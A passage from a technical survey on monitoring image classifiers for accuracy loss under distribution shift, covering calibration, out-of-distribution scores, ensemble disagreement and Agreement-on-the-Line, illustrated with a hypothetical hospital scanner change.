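Both failures occurred on the unseen subtypes. The AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions fell by between 0.15 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-25 and the BREEDS tasks (on ImageNet-25, from 0.93 to 0.78) and by 0.05 on iNaturalist. Temperature scaling fitted on seen subtypes reduced ResNet-50's ECE on unseen ones from 0.217 to 0.178 on ImageNet-25 and from 0.193 to 0.083 on iNaturalist, while the ECE on seen subtypes was 0.014 after scaling on both datasets. When Su and colleagues chose the temperature using labels from the unseen subtypes, the ECE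 there dropped to between 0.02 and 0.05 but rose to about 0.10 on seen subtypes, so no single temperature suited both.

Temperature scaling on source data can still make an alarm somewhat more sensitive, because confidences very close to 1 change little when the logits change. With two classes, narrowing the gap between the logits from 5 to 4 lowers confidence from 0.993 to 0.982. At a temperature of 2, the same change lowers it from 0.92 to 0.88.

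Temperature scaling can change the ranking of inputs by confidence when there are more than two classes, although Su and colleagues write that it cannot. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a counterexample with three classes. One input has the logits −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowers the first input's confidence from 0.576 to 0.411 and the second's from 0.512 to 0.428, which reverses their order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes the improvements from such reordering as small.

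A different score computed from the same logits sometimes ranks errors better than plain confidence does. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) reports that normalizing the logits improved the ranking for some ImageNet models and the gains carried over to ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs. But in the comparison in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), plain confidence was the best or close to the best at ranking errors under every shift except the arrival of new classes.

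### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

People often rely on the ranking to decide which predictions to pass to a human. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on satellite and aerial images. They used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its output, and simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severities.

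Mean accuracy over four datasets was 84% on clean images:

| | Accuracy at severity 3 | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

Almost every model became overconfident. Mean confidence under cloud, estimated by adding the average ECE to the average accuracy, was roughly 0.69 at severity 3 and 0.65 at severity 5. Between those two severities, accuracy fell by 19 points and confidence by about 4. A classifier's confidence ought to be low when cloud hides almost the entire image, since no classifier could do well on such an image.

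Lehmann and colleagues then deferred the 10% of images with the lowest confidence and measured how much more accurate the model was on the rest. The gain shrank to zero as severity rose, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. Part of this decline occurs because lower accuracy limits the possible gain. Deferring only wrong predictions would raise accuracy on the rest by 9 points when the model is 84% accurate, but by less than 2 points when it is 15% accurate. Still, a gain of zero means the deferred images contained no more errors than a random 10% would have.

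The usual remedies for overconfidence helped little. At cloud severity 3, the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery had an average ECE of 0.403 with temperature scaling and 0.400 without it. Ensembles of five helped somewhat at that severity, but less than Ovadia and colleagues' results might suggest, possibly because the five members shared one encoder and differed only in the linear classifier, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained whole networks separately. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images.

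Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images did not help either, because the rank correlation between ECE on clean images and ECE at cloud severity 3 was 0.07. Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery were more overconfident than those pretrained on photographs, with an average ECE of 0.40 at that severity against 0.24. Their internal features also changed less when the images were corrupted, which may be why their confidence stayed high. Lehmann and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, since the two groups also differ in architecture and size.

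### Good calibration without a warning

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three newer families of image model with extensive pretraining, were underconfident on ImageNet. As corruption became more severe, their expected calibration error (ECE) fell, while that of older networks rose.

This underconfidence can keep an alarm from detecting a loss of accuracy. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86% and an ECE of 0.094, so its mean confidence was about 77%. If accuracy fell to 77% while confidence stayed the same, the two would match and the alarm would not go off. Hekler and colleagues found that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in the newer models too, though by less than in older ones. Correcting the underconfidence on source data with temperature scaling made EVA's calibration worse at the highest shift severity,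 raising its ECE by 0.034.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a different scanner, tissue stain or region, rather than simulated corruption. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the data used for recalibration helped most. But improving calibration under shift often made it worse on source data, which could change the baseline an alarm uses to measure a drop in confidence.

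### Which shifts confidence follows

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) proved in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that a model calibrated on source data stays calibrated under covariate shift if and only if, among inputs given the same confidence, the average probability of a correct prediction is the same before and after the shift. When this condition holds, mean confidence on the shifted data equals accuracy.

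The condition holds when the new inputs are a different mix of familiar ones and the model's confidence already distinguishes the easy ones from the hard ones. This was the case in the earlier example with the input values a and b, where confidence and accuracy both fell to 83.5% under covariate shift. The condition fails when the model has the same confidence on groups where its accuracy differs. Suppose a model has confidence 0.9 on two equally large groups of patients, but is right on 98% of one group and 82% of the other, for an overall accuracy of 90%. If only the second group remains, accuracy drops by 8 points and confidence stays at 0.9.

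Confidence also partly follows visible damage to images. The proportion was about 0.6 in Su and colleagues' corruption test and apparently nearer 0.3 under the simulated clouds. Confidence is a weaker guide to new subtypes and classes, and it does not change under a pure concept shift.

This matters when someone sets an alarm threshold. In a batch of 1,000 images, even a drop of a few points in mean confidence would usually stand out from chance variation, so an alarm could detect many of these shifts. But the drop alone isn't enough to work out how much accuracy has fallen. Suppose the hospital tolerates a 10-point fall in accuracy and uses corrupted images to set its threshold. At a ratio of 0.6, the alarm should fire when mean confidence falls by 6 points. If the shift instead comes from new subtypes of disease, with a ratio of 0.35, confidence will not fall that far until accuracy has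 dropped by about 17 points.

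## Flagging single inputs with out-of-distribution scores

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is computed for each input, unlike mean confidence, which is averaged over a whole week of predictions. The system flags inputs with extreme scores. A hospital could send flagged scans to a radiologist and track whether the number of flags rises from week to week. Common scores use the classifier's logits, its internal features, or a separate model of the inputs.

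### Scores computed from the logits

The simplest score is confidence, or maximum softmax probability, and inputs with low confidence are flagged. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, although mean confidence on the scenes was still 72%. For a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, confidence separated that text from weblogs with an AUROC of only 0.61.

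Confidence takes almost no extra computation, but rounding can make it less useful for detecting errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded a Vision Transformer's top probability to exactly 1 for 82% of CIFAR-10 images, so those images could no longer be ranked by confidence. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions from 0.86 to 0.95.

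Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which combines all the logits $z_k$:

$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1. High energy marks an input as unusual. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as the logits 7, 6 and 5, and so the same confidence of 0.67, but their energies are −2.41 and −7.41. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

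With thresholds set to accept 95% of source images, confidence scores failed to flag an average of 51% of images from six other collections, and energy scores failed to flag 33%. The average AUROC differed much less, at 0.909 for confidence and 0.919 for energy, and energy did slightly worse than confidence on images of house numbers.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of source inputs. But the usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so it does not directly set their overall level. *TriScore* (2026) describes a related problem in which some classes have systematically larger logits than others, so an input can have low energy merely because it resembles one of those classes. *TriScore* therefore subtracts the average source logits before computing the energy.

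### Distances between features

The features of an input are the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far these features lie from the nearest class. They computed the mean features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input with features $f(x)$ is then

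$$M(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix gives more weight to directions in which source data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 1. An input 2 units from the class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, and an input 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 4.

For a CIFAR-10 network at the same 95% setting, confidence flagged 32% of house-number images and the plain Mahalanobis distance flagged 55%. Lee and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96% by slightly altering each input before scoring it and combining distances from several layers.

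The formula works best if the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that it failed. Their alternative scales every feature vector to length 1, stores the training vectors, and scores each new input by its distance to the $k$-th nearest stored vector. They chose $k$ = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Without the scaling, nearly all OOD images went undetected in one of their ImageNet tests.

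The table compares the scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The times and AUROCs come from Sun and colleagues, who averaged the AUROCs over four collections of images from other classes.

| Score | What it uses | What it needs besides the classifier | Time per image | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | differences between logits | nothing | 7.0 ms | 0.82 |
| Energy | all logits, including their level | nothing | 7.0 ms | 0.86 |
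| Mahalanobis distance | features | class means and a covariance matrix from labelled training data | 35.8 ms | 0.55 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | features | stored features of the training data | 10.3 ms | 0.84 |
| Density | the input itself | a separately trained generative model | not measured | not measured |

Storing only 1% of the training images cut the nearest-neighbour time to 7.0 ms with almost no drop in performance. Which score works better depends heavily on the new images. At the 95% setting, nearest-neighbour distance missed 11% of texture images, compared with 54% for energy, but it missed 78% of photographs of places, compared with 65% for energy. Training with a loss that pulls images of the same class together in feature space raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC to 0.91.

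### Density from a generative model

A generative model trained on the source inputs can estimate their probability density, $p(x)$, and flag inputs where it is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method can fail badly, even though it seems the most direct way to measure how unusual an input is. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and images of house numbers averaged 2.39, so a density alarm would have rated the house numbers as more ordinary than the source data. Two other types of generative model had the same problem.

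Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why even a perfect density model can mislead. Suppose half the source images show 1,000 breeds of dog and half show 10 breeds of cat. Each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so the model scores dogs as far more unusual than cats, although both are in the source data. The probability that an input comes from outside the source also depends on what outside inputs look like, and the source density contains no information about that.

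### From a threshold to a weekly count

Setting the usual threshold requires only source data. Suppose the hospital wants to flag 5% of ordinary scans. It scores 2,000 source scans, sorts them from least to most unusual, and uses the 1,900th score as the threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes this rule for nearest-neighbour distance. The hospital should use scans it held back from training. If the scans are also in the stored set, each one is its own nearest neighbour, so the threshold is too low and flags more than 5% of new source scans.

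This choice sets how often the score flags ordinary scans, but not how many unusual scans it will catch, because that depends on scans the hospital has not yet seen.

The share of flagged scans then serves as a batch signal. In a normal week of 1,000 scans, the hospital expects about 50 flags. If scans are independent, chance variation is typically about 7 flags a week. The threshold is also estimated, from 2,000 scans, so the true flag rate could easily be 4% or 6%, which would shift the count by 10 every week. A week with 200 flags is far outside both margins, but a week with 65 might not reflect any change in the scans.

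The count of flagged inputs hardly changes if every score rises but few cross the threshold, so it helps to track the average score as well. A shift can also make inputs score as more ordinary, as happened when Glow scored the house numbers, and then the number of flags falls. The alarm should therefore respond to unusually low counts too.

### Unusual scans and misread scans

Suppose the hospital's score flags 200 of the 1,000 scans in a week after the scanner change. The classifier misreads 250 scans that week, and 80 of them are among the flagged ones:

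| | Misread | Read correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 170 | 630 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The model is wrong on only 40% of the flagged scans, and the flags catch only 32% of its errors. It is also wrong on 21% of the scans without a flag. The flags are somewhat useful, since the 200 flagged scans contain 80 errors and 200 scans picked at random would contain about 50. If a radiologist corrected every flagged error, accuracy would rise from 75% to 83%, still well below the original 90%.

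The weekly count would have correctly raised an alarm. The share of flagged scans rose from 5% to 20%, and the error rate rose from 10% to 25%. The equal 15-point increases are a coincidence of the invented numbers. If the new scanner had only made the images brighter and the error rate had stayed at 10%, the score might still have flagged the same 200 scans.

### Testing the scores on errors

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should find a model's errors, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this. To measure how good a stand-in it is, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD input and no source input. They paired each of three source datasets with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with changes to the images (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial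 attacks, which are small alterations designed to cause errors. They used two networks with each pairing, for 54 tests in total.

Even when the OOD images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in over half of the tests. These errors were on source images, which it never flags. It missed more errors under image changes and attacks, and many of its flags there were on correct predictions. For example, one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 94% to 80% when Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness. If the brighter images count as OOD, a perfect detector flags all of them, and four out of five flags are on correct predictions.

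The 7% figure depends on how many new images the test contains, and it could be far worse in deployment. If 10 of the hospital's 1,000 scans show a disease that isn't on the classifier's list, and the classifier misreads 10% of the other 990, it makes 109 errors. A perfect detector of new diseases would catch 10 of them, or about 9%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on the same 54 tests. The monitors ranked differently when the goal was to find errors instead of OOD inputs, so a developer who picks the best OOD detector may not get the best error detector. One simple improvement was to fit the monitor only on training examples that the network classifies correctly. For one method, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of flagged inputs that were errors.

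Jaeger and colleagues similarly complained that separate groups of researchers were working on detecting errors, detecting OOD inputs and measuring uncertainty, each with its own tests, and that OOD researchers tested almost only on new classes. They compared the methods on a single set of tests that also included new subtypes, corrupted images and data from new places.

They scored each method by the error rate among the predictions that remain after discarding the most suspicious ones, averaged over every possible threshold. Suppose a score ranks four predictions from least to most suspicious, and only the third is wrong. Keeping one, two, three or four predictions gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 15%. If the wrong prediction had ranked last, the average would be 6%. The measure also rewards a more accurate classifier, so the fairest comparison uses the same one throughout.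 These are some of the results for a Vision Transformer, where lower is better:

| Source data | Shift | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | new subtypes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CAMELYON-17 (tissue images) | another hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | corruption | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | new classes from CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 4.9% |
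| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | new classes from the same collection | 26.7% | 36.0% |

Mahalanobis distance did better only on some of the new classes, generally those that looked very different from the source data. That advantage may be smaller in use, because Jaeger and colleagues left out errors on familiar classes when they scored the tests with new classes, to focus on the new ones. A hospital has to deal with both, and confidence ranked errors on familiar classes better. On BREEDS without any shift, confidence had an average error rate of 0.2%, against 0.5% for Mahalanobis distance.

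### Whether the scores detect unusual inputs at all

Guérin and colleagues assumed a perfect OOD detector, but Li and colleagues doubt that a classifier trained only on source data can provide even a reliable one. Feature distances measure whether the network represents an input in an unfamiliar way, and logit scores measure whether it is uncertain between the classes it was trained on, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

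In their clearest example, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. The task didn't require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. Its features for dogs largely overlapped with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the source images with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of source and OOD features, which a real monitor would not have, to find out how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the distance formula. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from a set of similar but new classes. Its AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect with the largest network, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, but they showed only that a linear classifier cannot remove it. Mahalanobis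 distance did worse than the linear classifier, and it improved by over 10 points on average when they kept only the most useful directions in feature space. Those directions differed between OOD sets, so nobody could choose them in advance.

Logit scores had similar problems. Across 14 networks trained or tested on ImageNet and three OOD sets, confidence missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the 95% setting. Confidence was also low for many ordinary photographs of several objects, where more than one label would be reasonable.

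A score that misses 66.5% of OOD images is poor at picking out individual scans, but it can still give a usable signal in a weekly count. It flags 33.5% of OOD images and 5% of source images. If a tenth of the hospital's scans were new and the score did equally well on them, the expected weekly count would rise from 50 to about 79, enough to stand out.

In one language test, Li and colleagues used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model had learned from many kinds of text, and they gave it sentence pairs based on image captions. All four logit scores missed at least 95% of these pairs, so they flagged them no more often than pairs from the source data. The scores failed to detect the shift, but they did not necessarily fail to detect errors. The caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have answered many of the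 pairs correctly.

The criticisms by Li and by Guérin conflict here, because a score that ignores harmless changes does badly as an OOD detector but well as an error detector. Measuring whether the model is undecided may be the wrong way to find new inputs, but it is closer to what a performance alarm needs, which fits the good results for confidence in the tests by Jaeger and colleagues. Li and colleagues say that many users would prefer a model that copes with noisy images or another hospital's scans to one that merely flags them. They found that the two aims can conflict. Training a network to be undecided on a collection of unrelated images improved its detection of most new classes, but cut its accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes by more than 10 points.

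Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a detector can learn to separate source and OOD inputs from source data alone if the two are always more than a known distance apart. They also proved that it is not enough for the two never to coincide. The detector in effect accepts any input within that distance of a training example and flags the rest, much like a nearest-neighbour score. A network's features can violate the distance requirement even when a person can easily tell the images apart, as the dogs and cats show.

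### New classes

The case for OOD scores is strongest when an input's correct class is not one the model can predict. The model cannot classify such an input correctly, so detecting it means detecting an error. In the tests with new classes by Guérin and colleagues, the perfect detector therefore flagged only inputs that the model misclassified.

Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 weekly scans show a disease that the classifier has no class for. If it still classifies 90% of the others correctly, its accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%. A score that flags 80% of the new scans and 5% of the rest would flag about 88 scans, including 40 that show the new disease and are therefore misclassified. The scanner change produced 200 flags, more than twice as many, but that count alone doesn't show that any scan was misclassified.

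The defence does not cover a new scanner or new subtypes of a known disease, because the correct answer is still on the list. It also holds only if the new class's scores differ from those of known classes and enough cases arrive to change the weekly count. The hospital cannot tell from the count alone whether a new disease or a new scanner caused the rise, but a radiologist who looks at a few dozen of the flagged scans probably can.

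## Using ensembles and Bayesian approximations to measure disagreement

A hospital can train a second classifier on the same source scans as the first and count how often the two disagree on new scans. Each scan has only one correct class, so at least one classifier is wrong whenever they disagree. The disagreement rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, whatever kind of shift has occurred. If they disagree on 30% of a week's scans, their average error rate for that week is at least 15%. Low disagreement does not guarantee low error, because both classifiers can give the same wrong answer.

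### Ways to obtain several predictions

The networks in a deep ensemble share an architecture and a labelled training set. Each starts from different random weights and is trained on the examples in a different order, so the networks give somewhat different answers on hard inputs.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Developers normally switch all units back on before using the model. With Monte Carlo dropout, they keep switching units off at random and pass each input through the network perhaps 20 times, which gives 20 slightly different predictions.

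A Bayesian last layer keeps the network's features $f(x)$ fixed and replaces the final layer's weights with a probability distribution over weights that fit the source data about equally well. With two classes and a bell-shaped distribution with mean $w$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the logit has mean $\mu = w^\top f(x)$ and variance $s^2 = f(x)^\top \Sigma f(x)$. The averaged probability is then approximately

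$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}}$$

A mean logit $\mu$ of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 when the variance $s^2$ is 0 and 0.79 when it is 10. If the features grow without limit from there, $\mu$ and $s$ grow in proportion and the probability levels off at 0.82, whereas an ordinary network's confidence would approach 1. But this method can only respond to differences that appear in the features. If a network's features for dogs are much like its features for cats, the method will assign no more uncertainty to dogs than to cats.

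| Method | Training | Each prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | five networks | five passes | five networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one network | 20 passes, for example | one network |
| Bayesian last layer | one network, then one pass over the training data | one pass and a small matrix calculation | one network and a covariance matrix |

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that running the members of an ensemble in parallel saves time but not computation. At 1,000 scans a week, the extra passes hardly matter, and training uses the most computation. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes deep ensembles as often impractical for large pretrained models.

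Ensembles designed to use less computation and memory can lose the disagreement that makes them useful. In BatchEnsemble, the members share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports a small test on handwritten digits in which four such members gave almost identical predictions, even on shifted inputs, while the members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) starts from one trained network, randomly alters a hidden layer, and adjusts the next layer so that predictions on calibration data barely change. The altered copies can still disagree on other inputs, and they take much less computation to build and much less memory to store than a deep ensemble.

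### Splitting the entropy

An ensemble can be undecided because every member is undecided or because the members contradict each other. For $M$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$, the total entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The sum is the average member entropy. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information, which is 0 when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Here are two scans read by four members:

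| | Probability of cancer from each member | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar scan | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both scans, so their total entropy is the same. Researchers usually interpret the average member entropy as ambiguity in the image itself (aleatoric uncertainty) and the mutual information as a lack of relevant training data (epistemic uncertainty). Mutual information would miss some harmful shifts, even though this interpretation suggests using it as the alarm. If a new scanner blurs the images until every member gives 0.5, the error rate approaches 50% while the mutual information stays at 0.

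*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether disagreement between an ensemble's members adds information beyond the members' own uncertainty. The study used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five networks, and measured disagreement as the variation in predicted probabilities between members. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on source images. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for shifted and source images. On these shifts, then, disagreement rose along with each network's own uncertainty, which an operator could have measured with a single network.

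Mutual information may also shrink as models grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) treats each group of networks as a single member of a larger ensemble. As the groups grow, their average predictions become more alike until the mutual information vanishes, even though the networks inside each group still disagree. The paper also reports a similar collapse in wider single networks.

### Why disagreement can equal error

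Two networks that are each wrong on 20% of inputs could disagree on between 0 and 40% of them. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate. They trained copies of a ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, changing only the random starting weights. The average error was 33.7%, and pairs of copies disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When the copies were also trained on separate sets of images, the average error was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%.

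Their explanation considers all the networks that one training procedure could produce with different random choices. With two classes, it goes as follows:

1. Take all the inputs on which a share $q$ of these networks predicts class 0 and the rest predict class 1. Two networks picked at random disagree on such an input with probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
2. Assume that the votes are calibrated, meaning that a share $q$ of these inputs really belongs to class 0.
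3. A random network is wrong with probability $1-q$ on the inputs in class 0 and with probability $q$ on those in class 1. Its error rate is therefore $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, which is again $2q(1-q)$.
4. The two rates match for every value of $q$, so they also match over all inputs.

If 80% of the networks predict class 0 on a set of inputs, and 80% of those inputs belong to class 0, the error rate and the disagreement rate are both 32%. If calibration fails and only 60% of the inputs belong to class 0, the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%, but the disagreement rate stays at 32%.

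With more classes, a weaker form of calibration that averages over the classes is enough. Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between expected error and expected disagreement cannot exceed the calibration error of the votes. In the test with different starting weights, the gap was 3 percentage points and the limit was about 10. The theorem covers the average over many pairs of models, so it does not explain why disagreement within a single pair is usually close to the error too.

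### The calibration condition under shift

The condition must hold on the deployment data, and checking it there requires labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022) call the approach circular in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, because anyone with those labels could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their paper.

Kirsch and Gal also simplified the theory. If the ensemble gives class $k$ a share $\bar p_k$ of its votes, the expected disagreement on an input is $1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2$, which would also be the expected error if the ensemble's probabilities were correct. The same formula works for a single network's softmax probabilities. Disagreement used as an error estimate is therefore closely related to mean confidence, and it fails in the same way when the probabilities no longer match outcomes.

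To check whether disagreement and error rates stop matching, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same classes. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, but with an offset. These results are a problem for someone who wants to estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate, but less so for someone who only needs a signal that rises when error rises.

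Jiang and colleagues tested disagreement on real shifts, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use the change in agreement between source and deployment data, and do not need agreement to equal accuracy. Earlier work had shown that when many models' accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on source data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Drawing that line requires labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows such a line, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks lie close to the same line, and agreement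 can be measured without labels.

They first convert each rate with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which gives its position on a standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Then they fit a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$ to all pairs of models:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on deployment data}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on source data}) + b$$

Suppose the fit at the hospital gives $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.3$, so that a pair agreeing on 88% of source scans agrees on about 74% of the new ones. The deployed classifier's source accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale. Applying the line gives 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.72, which converts back to an accuracy of about 77%. The true accuracy in this invented example is 75%.

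This simple version is called ALine-S. A variant, ALine-D, also uses how far each model's own agreements lie from the line. For every pair, it sets the average of the two unknown deployment accuracies, on the probit scale, equal to

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{deployment agreement}) + a\,\bigl[\text{average } \Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{source agreement})\bigr]$$

It then solves all these equations together by least squares, which requires at least three models.

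The table compares ALine-D with two simpler estimates, the plain agreement rate and mean confidence. $R^2$ measures how closely the agreement rates follow a straight line, and a value of 1 means they follow it exactly.

| Deployment data | $R^2$ of agreement | ALine-D, average error in points | Plain agreement | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
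| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| fMoW (satellite images from other years and regions) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from another hospital) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs from other cameras) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 4.5 |

A low $R^2$, which can be computed without labels, is a sign that the estimate is unreliable, as it was for the tissue images. The method has no general proof and relies on a pattern that Baek and colleagues observed only in neural networks. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the agreement line and the accuracy line differed.

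The fit also needs models of varying quality, because five equally good networks produce a cluster of points instead of a line. Baek and colleagues obtained this range by saving copies of one network at intervals during training, which takes less compute than training several networks. The average error with these copies was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, compared with 1.1 and 2.1 with separately trained models.

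### Where the line breaks

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 models in total. On each dataset, they compared the models' ranking by predicted accuracy with their ranking by true accuracy. The rank correlation was above 0.7 on 20 of the datasets and reached 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It was only 0.16 on CelebA, a dataset of face images, and was negative on Camelyon17 (−0.64) and on chest X-rays of ill women from CheXpert (−0.53). On those last two datasets, models with higher predicted accuracy tended to be less accurate.

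Most blond people in CelebA's training data are women. Yu and colleagues suggest that models learn this association and confidently label blond men as not blond. Retraining with a new random start would not remove the association, because every copy trains on the same misleading data. Their test ranks many models on one dataset, and it shows that higher agreement can accompany worse performance on medical images. A poor ranking does not prove that an alarm would fail, because an alarm follows one model over time.

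Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network raise a related problem because they start with the same features. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making these models differ: different random starting weights in the last layer, a different order of training examples, or a different 10% of the training data. The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true performance.

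| Difference between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of examples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

When the copies were trained with a different order or subset of the data, they agreed almost as often on new data as on source data, so the line underestimated the loss of accuracy. Combining language models from different families, such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama, also worked well. The largest of these models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

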